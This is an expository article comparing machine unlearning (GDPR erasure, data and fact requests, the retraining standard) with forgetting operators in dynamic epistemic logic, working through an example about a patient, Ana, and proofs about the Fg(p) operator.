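# Dynamic epistemic logic's forgetting operators as a specification for machine unlearning

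## What do unlearning researchers and logicians mean by forgetting?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge without fully retraining it. Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of formal logic that describes how events change what an agent knows. The two fields mean different things by forgetting. An unlearning researcher adjusts the parameters of a neural network, usually because someone has asked for certain material to be removed. A logician defines forgetting as an event, with exact rules for working out which statements about the agent's knowledge are true afterward. The two literatures developed separately, and no published work appears to apply the logic's forgetting operators to machine unlearning, so a comparison has to start from each field's basic notions.

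### Why people want models to forget

Unlearning research began with privacy, and most of the early work was motivated by European data protection law. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) traces the term "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, to have an organisation delete their personal data, and Article 16 gives them the right to have it corrected. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, lists erasure among the most frequently exercised data protection rights.

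Erasing data from a database means deleting a row, but a model has no rows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can find a single training example among a model's parameters and cut it out. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report that the European Data Protection Board commissioned without adopting its views, therefore lists two things to delete instead of one: the personal data used in training and their influence on the trained model. Bogen and colleagues note that how far Article 17 of the GDPR applies to models is still under debate.

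The obvious remedy is to take out the data and train a new model on the rest. This is very expensive for a large model, and opinions differ on whether anyone can demand it. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) present two views in *Models in the dark*. The legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues find a basis in Article 17 for demanding full retraining, since no other method comes with a proven guarantee. The French regulator, CNIL, holds that a company may in principle refuse because of the cost. Unlearning is attractive in large part because a cheap procedure with the same result would remove that ground for refusal.

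Copyright and safety joined privacy as motives for unlearning once generative AI spread. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their articles, and unlearning looks like a way to remove a work from a trained model. Safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or mount a cyberattack. One of their benchmarks, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, and a lower score after unlearning counts as success. Bogen and colleagues had found 810 preprints on unlearning or model forgetting by early December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

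### Requests about data and requests about facts

Suppose a model's training data include a letter in which Dr Bell writes about a patient called Ana. Ana might make a data request, asking the developer to remove the letter and its influence on the model. Or she might make a fact request, asking the developer to remove from the model the fact that she is Dr Bell's patient, whatever the source of that information. The training data or facts that someone asks to have removed are called the forget set.

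The retraining standard is a widely accepted measure of success for data requests. Under this standard, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. If a local newspaper in the training data also mentions that Ana sees Dr Bell, a model retrained without the letter may still give the right answer, in which case the unlearned model should too. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that the model gained from the forget set. They illustrate this with a classifier of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. The retrained classifier still recognises the two circles because its training data contains plenty of others, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain.

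The same thing happens outside diagrams. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. They do contain people's own photographs, some from Disney World, and Bogen and colleagues show that the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces an image that resembles him. A film studio that had made a data request would have got what it asked for, but it would probably not be satisfied.

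The retraining standard can also require removing more than the requester intended. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. If those examples made the model better at mathematics in general, and a model retrained without them would be worse, the developer has to remove that improvement too.

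A fact request raises a different problem, because someone has to decide what the fact covers. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Training records don't settle this, so they call such requests policy-defined and want to keep the word "unlearning" for data requests. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, using "untraining" for the removal of specific examples and "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. It remains common to use "unlearning" for both.

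A developer also cannot always turn a fact request into a data request by collecting the documents that contain the fact, because there may be none. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday in one training text, and Susan is in Philadelphia in another. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no text states this. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the usual procedure is to collect texts about the person or topic and use them as the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that such a set can miss records that contributed to the knowledge.

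So a request to forget a fact needs its own definition of success, based on what the model knows rather than which documents it was trained on. Epistemic logic is a theory of what it means for an agent to know a fact.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

Liang and Wáng (2026), in *Epistemic Skills*, date the foundations of epistemic logic to work by von Wright in 1951 and Hintikka in 1962. The language starts from atoms, basic statements that the logic does not break into parts. Two will do for the example:

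- p: Ana is Dr Bell's patient.
- q: Ana lives in Leeds.

The usual connectives combine atoms into longer statements: ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", and p → q means "if p then q". Each atom is either true or false, so the two atoms p and q give four possible situations, or worlds.

- In w1, Ana is Dr Bell's patient and lives in Leeds.
- In w2, she is Dr Bell's patient and lives somewhere else.
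- In w3, she is not Dr Bell's patient and lives in Leeds.
- In w4, she is not Dr Bell's patient and lives somewhere else.

Suppose w1 is the actual world. The agent, which could be a person or a program, has seen the full list of Dr Bell's patients but has never come across Ana's address. It can therefore rule out w3 and w4, where her name is not on the list, but it cannot tell w1 from w2. If w3 were the actual world, the agent would have seen that Ana was not on the list, and it could not tell w3 from w4. A possible-worlds model represents this as a set of worlds with a relation R between them, where w R v means that an agent in w cannot rule out v. Here R splits the four worlds into two pairs, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}.

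The operator K stands for "the agent knows that". Its definition is a single clause, in which φ may be any statement of the language:

Kφ is true in w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that w R v.

In w1 the worlds to check are w1 and w2. The atom p is true in both, so Kp is true and the agent knows that Ana is Dr Bell's patient. The atom q is true in w1 and false in w2, so Kq and K¬q are both false and the agent does not know whether q. The definition does not depend on how the agent acquired its knowledge, so two agents who consider the same worlds possible know the same things, even if one read the patient list and the other overheard a receptionist.

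### Events that change what the agent knows

A public announcement is an event that removes every world in which the announced statement is false. Suppose someone reliable tells the agent that Dr Bell takes only patients who live in Leeds. Applied to Ana, this is the statement p → q, which is false only in w2, where she is a patient but lives elsewhere. With w2 removed, an agent in w1 considers only w1 possible, and q is true there. The agent now knows that Ana lives in Leeds, though nobody has told it where she lives. An agent in w3 would learn the rule about Dr Bell's patients but still could not tell w3 from w4.

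An action model describes an event by its possible versions, their preconditions, the facts they change, and which versions the agent cannot tell apart. A public announcement is an action model with one version, whose precondition is the announced statement. If a letter with Ana's address arrives in the state before the announcement, the event has two versions: e, in which the address is in Leeds, with precondition q, and f, in which it is elsewhere, with precondition ¬q. The update pairs each world with the version that can happen in it, which produces (w1, e), (w2, f), (w3, e) and (w4, f). The agent confuses two new worlds if it confused the old worlds and also confuses the versions. If the letter stays sealed, the agent cannot tell e from f, so it still cannot tell (w1, e) from (w2, f) and knows no more about q than before. If it opens the letter, it can tell these worlds apart and knows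 q.

Neither version of the letter changes any fact about Ana. An event in which she moves away from Leeds would change one, because it makes q false in every world where it happens. Some presentations leave such events out. For example, *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) defines "standard event models" by versions, preconditions and a relation, with no changes of fact. It also uses the clause for K given above to define belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false.

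Events that only eliminate worlds are better suited to adding information than to removing it. Belardinelli and Zhang give the example of Alice, who believes that she locked her office. When Bob tells her that the door was open, the update removes every world in which it was shut, which were the only worlds she considered possible. Every statement is then vacuously true in all remaining worlds, because there are none, so Alice ends up believing both that the door was open and that it was not. Ideally, the update would restore a world that she had excluded.

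Logicians model this in several ways. Liang and Wáng divide them into syntactic methods, which remove sentences from the agent's beliefs, and semantic methods, which erase an atom's truth value or narrow what the agent is aware of. In their own system, an agent forgets by losing a skill that let it tell worlds apart. If we treat access to the patient list as such a skill, the agent in the example can no longer tell w1 from w3 once it loses the list. It again considers all four worlds possible and no longer knows whether Ana is Dr Bell's patient.

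### What the standard logic gives every agent

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, requires that every world be related to itself, that R run in both directions, and that w be related to u whenever w is related to v and v to u. These requirements sort the worlds into separate groups, like the two pairs above. The agent can distinguish between groups but not between worlds in the same group. Because every world is related to itself, whatever the agent knows is true.

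Every S5 agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, a property called deductive closure. In symbols, if Kφ and K(φ → ψ) are true, then so is Kψ. This is because if φ and φ → ψ are both true in every world the agent cannot rule out, ψ must be true in all those worlds too. In the example of Dr Bell's patients, the agent already knew p, so when it learned p → q from the announcement, it also knew q. The model has no separate step of reasoning, so the agent knows q as soon as w2 is removed. The agent also knows every logical truth, however long, because a logical truth is true in all worlds.

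The agent also has introspection, meaning that it knows what it knows and what it does not know. If Kφ is true then KKφ is true, and if Kφ is false then K¬Kφ is true. In the original state, the agent does not know q in either w1 or w2, because the two worlds belong to the same group. So "the agent does not know q" is true in every world that it cannot rule out, and it therefore knows that it does not know where Ana lives. Introspection depends on R dividing the worlds into groups, whereas deductive closure follows from the clause for K for any R.

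### What counts as a specification

A specification is a statement of what must be true after an operation, exact enough to tell success from failure regardless of the method. For sorting a list, the specification is that the output contains the same items as the input and that they are in ascending order. Programmers have many ways to sort a list, and one can check the output of any of them against those two conditions without knowing which method produced it.

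The retraining standard is a specification in this sense, although retraining can also be used as a method. In reply to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model, Yoon and colleagues say that the expense makes success harder to reach or check but does not change what a claim of success means. A developer might try to meet the standard by splitting the training data into shards beforehand, so that only the shard with Ana's letter needs retraining, a technique that Shrishak describes under the name SISA. Another might keep training the model to make it less likely to output the letter. A third might put a filter in front of the model. The standard applies to all three attempts, and the filter fails it because the model's parameters are unchanged.

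Researchers give less guidance on fact requests. Qiu and colleagues say that an unlearned language model should no longer memorise the content to be forgotten while "preserving all other content". This leaves open what counts as other content. Presumably the model should still know where Ana lives. It is less clear whether it should keep the rule that Dr Bell takes only patients from Leeds, or an appointment record from which anyone could work out who Ana's doctor is. Xu and colleagues offer something closer to a test. An operator sets limits in advance on the target's remaining influence, the loss of useful abilities and the change to unrelated behaviour, and the operation passes only if it stays within all three limits in every condition tested. But somebody must already have said what the target is. In the procedure they recommend, the first stage has to turn a request into an "authorized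 specification", and the failure they list for that stage is an ambiguous target.

Dynamic epistemic logic expresses statements of this kind as [e]φ, which means "after event e, φ is true". If !(p → q) is the announcement about Dr Bell's patients, then [!(p → q)]Kq is true in w1, which anyone can check by deleting w2 and looking at what is left. Some of these logics include a forgetting operator, Fg(p), the event after which the agent no longer knows whether p is true. For Ana, one would want [Fg(p)](¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) to hold, and an agent who knew q beforehand to still know it. Neither condition mentions letters, parameters or training runs. Could these conditions serve as the specification for an unlearned model?

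## How does a forgetting operator remove one fact and keep the rest?

Those two conditions can serve as a specification only if some event satisfies them. Announcements are the simplest events that change knowledge, but they cannot make an agent forget a plain fact such as p.

### Why announcements cannot cause forgetting

In the example's original state, the agent in w1 knows p because p is true in both w1 and w2. An announcement can remove w2, but it cannot add a world where p is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) defines it, an announcement does not change the relation between the remaining worlds or the truth value of any atom in them. So if p was true in every world the agent could not rule out, it is still true in those that remain.

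One can reach the same conclusion without drawing any worlds, by using reduction axioms. A reduction axiom replaces a statement about what holds after an event with an equivalent statement about what holds before it. With ↔ for "if and only if", two of the axioms for announcements are:

- [!ψ]p ↔ (ψ → p)
- [!ψ]Kφ ↔ (ψ → K[!ψ]φ)

Substituting p for φ in the axiom for K and then applying the axiom for atoms gives [!ψ]Kp ↔ (ψ → K(ψ → p)). An agent that knows p also knows ψ → p, by deductive closure, so the right-hand side is true. The agent therefore still knows p after any announcement ψ.

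Making the event private does not help. In any action model that doesn't change the facts, such as the letter with Ana's address, each new world inherits the truth value of p from the old world it came from. If p was true in all the old worlds the agent considered, it is true in all the new ones. Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, call the result of such an event a refinement and treat refinements as the ways agents can become better informed. They also point out that running an announcement backwards is not enough to produce forgetting. A given model and announcement lead to exactly one new model, but many earlier models could have led to that same result, so going back requires choosing among them.

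Behind all this is a principle called perfect recall. If an agent knows that φ will be true after an event, then after the event it knows φ:

K[e]φ → [e]Kφ

To know φ after an event, an agent that cannot tell which version of the event is taking place must already know that φ will be true after every version it cannot rule out. *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic* (2015) lists the counterpart in logics of time as the axiom for agents with perfect recall who can also see a clock: an agent that knows φ will hold at the next moment will know φ at that moment. So an agent that knows p, and knows that an announcement cannot change whether p is true, cannot lose its knowledge of p through an announcement.

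Stated in terms of worlds, perfect recall means that if an agent cannot tell two worlds apart after an update, it could not tell apart the old worlds they came from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* mentions a result by Johan van Benthem that lists this among the defining properties of updating with action models. Such an update therefore never merges groups of worlds that the agent could tell apart. Losing a skill in Liang and Wáng's system does merge them, so it is not an update of this kind.

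An agent can still lose some knowledge through an announcement, but only knowledge about its own ignorance. In an example from *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012), Ann tells Bob, "There is a butterfly on your head and you don't know it." Beforehand, Bob considers two worlds possible, one with a butterfly and one without. The announcement removes the world without one, so Bob now knows about the butterfly and Ann's statement is no longer true. Since Bob had introspection, he used to know that he did not know about the butterfly, and he has now lost that knowledge.

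Sentences of the form "p, and you do not know p" (p ∧ ¬Kp) are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) calls a statement successful if it stays true after someone announces it and self-refuting if announcing it always makes it false. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) gives the Moore sentence as the standard example of a self-refuting statement. Yamada also shows that in S5 a statement φ is impossible to know exactly when it is equivalent to its own Moore sentence, "φ, and the agent does not know φ".

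These cases do not provide a way to forget p. Belardinelli and Zhang recall that an announcement cannot make a statement false if the statement is built only from atoms, negated atoms, "and", "or" and the agent's knowledge or belief. Kp and K(p ∧ Kq) are both such statements. An announcement can remove a piece of knowledge only if that knowledge includes a claim that the agent does not know something.

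### An event that might have changed the fact

Under perfect recall, an agent still knows p after an event if it knew beforehand that p would be true afterwards. An event that might change whether p is true can therefore make the agent forget p, because the agent can't know beforehand that p will be true afterwards.

In *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, van Ditmarsch and Kooi study events that can change facts as well as knowledge. In one of their events, Bill flips a coin under a cup without looking at it, while Anne considers it possible that he has. Suppose instead that Anne has already seen that the coin shows heads, and that Bill leaves it alone while her back is turned. The coin still shows heads, but Anne no longer knows this, even with perfect recall, because she cannot tell whether Bill flipped it.

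Van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues (2009), in *Introspective Forgetting*, use this device to define an operator for forgetting an atom. The event Fg(p) has three versions, all of which can happen in any world:

- n leaves p as it is.
- 1 makes p true.
- 0 makes p false.

The agent cannot tell the versions apart, and n is the one that actually occurs. The update replaces each world w with three copies, (w, n), (w, 1) and (w, 0). Every atom keeps its value in (w, n). The atom p becomes true in (w, 1) and false in (w, 0), while all other atoms keep their values. In (w, i), the agent considers (v, j) possible exactly when it considered v possible in w before the event, for any versions i and j. If w was the actual world before the event, (w, n) is the actual world after it.

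The actual version is n, so the real value of p does not change. For example, forgetting that Ana is Dr Bell's patient does not take her off his list. The assignments to p happen only in copies that the agent cannot rule out. At least one version must assign a value to p because, as the letter showed, an event that leaves p unchanged in every version also leaves Kp unchanged.

The operator makes new worlds even though the model already has w3 and w4, where Ana is not a patient. One reason is that those worlds may be missing. If someone had publicly announced p, only w1 and w2 would be left, and because p is true in both, no change to the relation between them could make the agent ignorant of p. Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2015) give another reason in *Forgetting complex propositions*. An agent's beliefs may come with a ranking of the possibilities it has set aside,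 from fairly plausible to absurd, so one can bring back the most plausible of them. With knowledge, there is no obvious ranking of the worlds the agent has ruled out. Copying the worlds it still considers possible, and changing only p in the copies, avoids having to choose among the ones it has ruled out. Their definition has the same structure, with one unaltered copy of the model and two altered ones. They extend it to compound statements, where one also has to decide which atoms to change.

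The drawback of allowing events to change facts is that they can then turn almost any finite state of information into any other, as Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove. The main restrictions are that an agent with contradictory beliefs cannot recover from them and that only finitely many atoms may differ. They call the result both strong and weak, because events can bring about any consistent description and the current state therefore hardly limits the next one. Such an event could just as well erase everything the agent knows, or convince it that Ana is somebody else's patient. Fg(p) is a plausible account of forgetting one fact because of its particular choice of three versions. That choice needs its own justification, which is a proof that the operator removes p and disturbs nothing separate from p.

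### Ana's case, world by world

Suppose the agent has seen Dr Bell's patient list and opened the letter with Ana's address. It considers only w1 possible and knows both p and q. After Fg(p), it considers three worlds possible.

| World | p: Ana is Dr Bell's patient | q: Ana lives in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| (w1, n), the actual world | true | true |
| (w1, 1) | true | true |
| (w1, 0) | false | true |

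The atom p is true in two of these worlds and false in the other, so the agent knows neither p nor ¬p. Since q is true in all three, the agent still knows that Ana lives in Leeds. Both conditions from the request about Ana hold.

If the agent had never opened the letter, it would start from w1 and w2 and end with six worlds, three from each. These six include all four combinations of truth values for p and q, so the agent would have forgotten p and would still not know q. It would not consider any copy of w3 or w4, because these belonged to a different group, but the altered copies of w1 and w2 already contain the same combinations.

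The agent that inferred q from p and the rule about Dr Bell's patients also considers only w1 possible, so forgetting p leaves it with the same three worlds as the agent that read the letter. It still knows that Ana lives in Leeds, although it has lost one of the two premises it inferred this from. The possible-worlds model contains no record of why an agent knows something, so the operator cannot treat the two agents differently.

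### Deriving the result from the axioms

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi give reduction axioms for every event in their framework. Applied to the three versions of Fg(p), and with [Fg(p)] meaning the same as [n], these yield the following, where r is any atom other than p and x is any of the three versions:

- [x]r ↔ r
- [n]p ↔ p, while [1]p is always true and [0]p is always false
- [x]¬φ ↔ ¬[x]φ
- [x](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([x]φ ∧ [x]ψ)
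- [x]Kφ ↔ (K[n]φ ∧ K[1]φ ∧ K[0]φ)

All the forgetting comes from the axiom for K. The agent knows φ after the event only if it knew beforehand that φ would be true whether p stayed the same, became true or became false. The axiom's right-hand side is the same whichever version x of the event occurs, because the agent cannot tell which one it was.

To find out whether the agent still knows p, put p for φ:

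[Fg(p)]Kp ↔ (K[n]p ∧ K[1]p ∧ K[0]p)

Since [0]p is always false, K[0]p would require the agent to know a contradiction. This is impossible in S5, where whatever the agent knows is true, so Kp is false after forgetting. If we substitute ¬p for φ, the other altered copy gives the same result. Since [1]¬p is always false, K¬p is also false after forgetting, so the agent does not know whether p is true.

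The agent also knows that it does not know whether p is true. Let I stand for ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p. The derivation just given works for all three versions, so [n]I, [1]I and [0]I are true in every world. The agent knows whatever is true in every world, so K[n]I, K[1]I and K[0]I hold, and by the axiom for K, [Fg(p)]KI holds too. This is the introspection in the title *Introspective Forgetting*. After ignorance forgetting, the agent can still consider whether Ana is Dr Bell's patient, and it knows that it has no answer. The other kind of forgetting removes p from the language that describes the agent's knowledge.

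Assuming S5 made the proof short, but the result holds without it. Fernández-Duque and colleagues assume nothing about the relation R and show that the agent ends up ignorant of the forgotten statement unless its knowledge was already contradictory. An agent with contradictory knowledge considers no worlds possible, so forgetting has none to copy and the agent still "knows" every statement afterwards.

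If a statement φ contains no K, [1]φ is φ with p replaced by something true, and [0]φ is φ with p replaced by something false. In any world, φ has the same truth value as one of the two, so K[n]φ is redundant in the axiom. The agent therefore knows φ after forgetting p if and only if it knew beforehand that φ would be true whichever value p had. For example, the rule about Dr Bell's patients, applied to Ana, is p → q. If p is true, the rule is equivalent to q, and if p is false, it holds trivially. So after Fg(p) the agent knows the rule if and only if it already knew that Ana lives in Leeds.

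### Why everything without p survives

*Introspective Forgetting* also includes a preservation theorem, under which a statement that does not contain p has the same truth value before and after Fg(p). In symbols, [Fg(p)]φ ↔ φ for every such φ.

The proof rests on a comparison between models called a bisimulation. Two worlds in different models are bisimilar if they agree on all atoms and if every step that the agent can take from one of them, to a world it cannot rule out, has a matching step from the other to a world that is again bisimilar. No statement about atoms and knowledge can be true in one of two bisimilar worlds and false in the other. For forgetting, one drops the requirement that the worlds agree on p and keeps the rest. Link each old world w to its three copies. Then:

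1. w and each of its copies agree on every atom except p, because the event changes nothing else.
2. If the agent in w cannot rule out v, then in any copy of w it cannot rule out the copies of v.
3. If the agent in a copy of w cannot rule out some copy of v, then it could not rule out v in w.

It follows that every statement without p has the same truth value at w and at each of its copies. For atoms other than p, this is the first point. If it holds for two statements, it also holds for their negations and their conjunction. If it holds for φ, it holds for Kφ, because the worlds the agent considers possible at a copy of w are copies of exactly those it considers possible at w. By induction, the result holds for every statement without p, however many times K occurs in it.

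The theorem shows that if Kq was true before the agent forgot p, it stays true, and the same holds for ¬Kq. The agent therefore gains no new knowledge about Ana's address when it forgets who her doctor is. The theorem also covers knowledge about knowledge, such as K¬Kq. For Fg(p), the "other content" that Qiu and colleagues want an unlearned model to preserve means exactly all statements in which p does not occur.

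How satisfactory this is depends on which facts the modeller has made separate atoms. Because of perfect recall, every world that the agent considers in the table comes from w1, where Ana was a patient. Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues mention logics with a "yesterday" operator, which can describe the state before an event. With that operator, the agent would not know whether Ana is Dr Bell's patient, but it would know that she was one before the event. The same happens without the operator if "Ana was Dr Bell's patient on Monday" is a separate atom, since it does not contain p. Anne likewise remembers seeing heads. That is right for a coin, but a patient who asked for her medical history to be forgotten would have reason to object.

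An agent that forgets p can also lose knowledge of some statements that contain p, even if it never knew whether p is true. An agent that has heard the rule about Dr Bell's patients, but has seen neither the list nor the letter, considers w1, w3 and w4 possible. After Fg(p) it also considers (w4, 1) possible, where Ana is a patient who lives outside Leeds, so it no longer knows that the rule holds for her. If somebody then tells it that she is a patient, it will no longer conclude that she lives in Leeds.

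### Other versions of the operator

One remedy is to let forgetting happen only to an agent that knows whether p is true. This means giving all three versions the precondition Kp ∨ K¬p, where ∨ means "or". In S5 the precondition is true in all the worlds of a group or in none of them, so adding it removes none of the worlds that a forgetting agent considers, and the results above still hold for that agent. The agent that had heard only the rule would now keep it, because the event could not take place. The remedy is partial, because an agent that knew the rule and knew that Ana was not a patient, but did not know her address, would still lose the rule. Every statement also counts as true after an event that cannot happen, as it does after the announcement of a falsehood, so a specification using this variant would have to require separately that the event is possible.

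Another variant makes two copies of each world instead of three. The copy (w, n) always duplicates (w, 1) if p was true in w, and (w, 0) if p was false. In the table above, for example, (w1, n) and (w1, 1) have the same truth values, and the agent considers the same worlds possible from either. The n copy is therefore unnecessary if the actual world is taken to be the copy that matches the real value of p. If either copy may be actual, the agent is just as ignorant, but the event may change whether Ana really is a patient. The three-copy version avoids this without looking up the value of p first.

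The same duplication explains why forgetting p twice has the same effect as forgetting it once. A second Fg(p) turns the three copies of each world into nine. As with the three, p is true in some copies and false in others, and the agent can't tell any of them apart. Matching copies of the same world that agree on p gives a bisimulation, this time for all atoms including p. With the precondition Kp ∨ K¬p, however, a second forgetting could not take place, because the agent no longer knows whether p is true.

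Two different atoms can be forgotten in either order, because setting p and then q gives the same truth values as setting q and then p, and in both cases the agent cannot tell which assignments took place. Each world ends up with nine copies, one for each pair of versions, so the model grows quickly as more atoms are forgotten.

The operator extends to several agents by giving each its own relation R. If a whole group forgets p, nobody in the group can tell the three versions apart, and the derivation from the axioms applies to each member separately. Each member is then ignorant of whether p is true in every world of the new model, so everyone knows that everyone is ignorant, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. A single agent can also forget while others watch. Suppose Dr Bell's receptionist knows whether Ana is a patient and can tell n, 1 and 0 apart. The receptionist still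 knows p after the event and knows that the agent has forgotten it. The agent knows that the receptionist could tell it whether Ana is a patient, because the receptionist knows the answer in every world the agent considers possible.

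## What changes when the thing to forget is a compound statement or a belief?

Fg(p) makes an agent forget a single atom. Unlearning requests often cover more, such as a rule (e.g. "Dr Bell takes only patients who live in Leeds"), two facts together, or a whole topic (e.g. the chemistry of nerve agents). Unlike an atom, which can be false in only one way, a compound statement can usually be false in several ways, and each may make the agent lose different knowledge.

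### Choosing which part to make false

Fernández–Duque and colleagues begin by breaking a compound statement into clauses. A clause consists of atoms and negated atoms joined by "or", such as ¬p ∨ q. For a statement π that does not contain K, they take the clauses that follow from π, leave out any that are true in every world, and keep only those that would no longer follow from π if they were any shorter. Together, the remaining clauses are equivalent to π. With p for "Ana is Dr Bell's patient" and q for "Ana lives in Leeds":

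- p ∧ q has two clauses, p and q.
- p → q has one clause, ¬p ∨ q.
- ¬(p → q) has two clauses, p and ¬q.

Logically equivalent statements have the same clauses, so the wording of a request makes no difference.

π is false if any one of its clauses is false, and a clause is false when everything in it is false. Several clauses could be falsified at once, but some combinations are contradictory and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Fernández–Duque and colleagues want to change as little as possible, so they falsify exactly one. Forgetting whether π, written Fg(π), then produces three copies of the model, just as Fg(p) does. One copy is unchanged. In the second, a clause of π is false in every world. In the third, a clause of ¬π is false in every world, so π is true in every world. Atoms outside the chosen clauses keep their values.

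[Fg(π)]φ is true if and only if φ is true after every choice of one clause of π and one clause of ¬π. If π is an atom p, there is only one choice, and the result is the familiar Fg(p).

The earlier agent, which considers only w1 possible, knows p and q, and therefore p → q. It now has to forget whether p → q. The only clause of p → q is ¬p ∨ q, so one altered copy must falsify this clause by making Ana a patient who lives outside Leeds. The other altered copy must make p → q true, and there are two ways to do that.

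| How the last copy makes p → q true | Combinations the agent then considers | Does it know p? | Does it know q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By making p false | p and q; p and ¬q; ¬p and q | No | No |
| By making q true | p and q; p and ¬q | Yes | No |

In both results, the agent no longer knows whether the rule holds for Ana, but it still knows who her doctor is in only one of them. Since the definition requires a statement to be true after every choice, neither [Fg(p → q)]Kp nor [Fg(p → q)]¬Kp is true here. A developer who used Fg(p → q) as a specification would have to accept either outcome or add a condition that excludes one of them.

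Fernández–Duque and colleagues' example for p → q also has two inequivalent results, although the difference is harder to see. The agent knows the same plain facts in both. In one result, it considers a world possible where p is false and q is true, and from which it would consider a world possible where both are true. In the other, it considers no such world possible.

The choice of clause does not always matter. If an agent has heard only the rule about Dr Bell's patients, then after forgetting whether p → q it considers all four combinations of p and q possible, whichever clause one chooses.

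### Forgetting two facts at once

Having a model forget p ∧ q does not make it forget both Ana's doctor (p) and her city (q), because a conjunction is already false when one half is false. Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove that an agent that knew p ∧ q still knows p or still knows q after forgetting whether p ∧ q. The proof depends on falsifying the same clause in every world of a copy. If the choice of clause may vary from world to world, the agent can forget both. Deep unlearning, which removes a fact so that nobody can infer it from the facts a model retains, involves a similar choice of what to give up.

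Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, recommend forgetting the disjunction p ∨ q instead, since an agent that knows either fact also knows the disjunction. Fernández–Duque and colleagues propose a "strong" version of their operator, which makes a separate copy for each clause of π and each clause of ¬π. One can also apply Fg(p) and then Fg(q). These are the results for an agent that initially knows both facts:

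| Operation | Combinations the agent then considers | What it still knows about p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting whether p ∧ q | p and q, plus one in which a single fact is false | One of the two facts |
| Strongly forgetting whether p ∧ q | All except ¬p and ¬q | At least one of them is true |
| Forgetting whether p ∨ q | p and q; ¬p and ¬q | They are both true or both false |
| Fg(p), then Fg(q) | All four | Nothing |

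The middle two operations remove both facts but leave a connection between them. After forgetting whether p ∨ q, an agent that hears that Ana lives in Leeds will conclude that she is Dr Bell's patient. After strongly forgetting whether p ∧ q, it will conclude the same if it hears that she lives somewhere else. Forgetting the atoms one at a time leaves no such connection, but someone has to list the atoms first, which is easy for Ana's doctor and address and much harder for the chemistry of nerve agents.

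Forgetting atoms is also unusually well behaved, since neither order nor repetition matters. Becker and colleagues took a set of postulates that James Delgrande had proposed for forgetting atoms and tried to carry them over to whole statements. Two of the resulting requirements are enough to cause trouble:

1. If φ implies ψ, then forgetting ψ and afterwards φ has the same result as forgetting φ alone.
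2. Forgetting φ and afterwards ψ has the same result as forgetting φ ∨ ψ.

Since p ∧ q implies p, the first requirement makes forgetting p ∧ q the same as forgetting p and then p ∧ q. The second requirement makes this the same as forgetting p ∨ (p ∧ q), which is equivalent to p. So forgetting p ∧ q has the same result as forgetting p. By the same argument, it has the same result as forgetting q, so forgetting p and forgetting q have the same result. This holds for any two statements, so forgetting who Ana's doctor is would have the same effect as forgetting the capital of France. If the agent must also lose whatever it is asked to forget, it loses every belief except the logical truths. Becker and colleagues conclude that forgetting statements needs different rules from forgetting atoms.

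### Forgetting that, and forgetting whether

Fernández–Duque and colleagues also define a simpler operation, forgetting that π, which adds only the copy in which π is false. An agent that knew π no longer knows it afterwards, but an agent that knew ¬π still does. For example, an agent that knows Ana is not Dr Bell's patient keeps this knowledge when it forgets that she is one, but loses it when it forgets whether she is one. Someone who asks a model to forget the result of a medical test presumably wants it to forget whether the result was positive, because a negative result can be as private as a positive one.

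Forgetting whether π can give a different result from forgetting that π and then forgetting that ¬π. Suppose the agent knows that Ana is neither a patient of Dr Bell nor a resident of Leeds, and let π be the statement that she is not both a patient of Dr Bell and a resident of Leeds. Forgetting that π adds a world where she is both. Forgetting that ¬π may then make it false that she lives in Leeds in every world, including the one just added, which produces a world where she is a patient who lives outside Leeds. Forgetting whether π in a single step cannot produce that world, because it alters only the worlds that the agent considered at the start.

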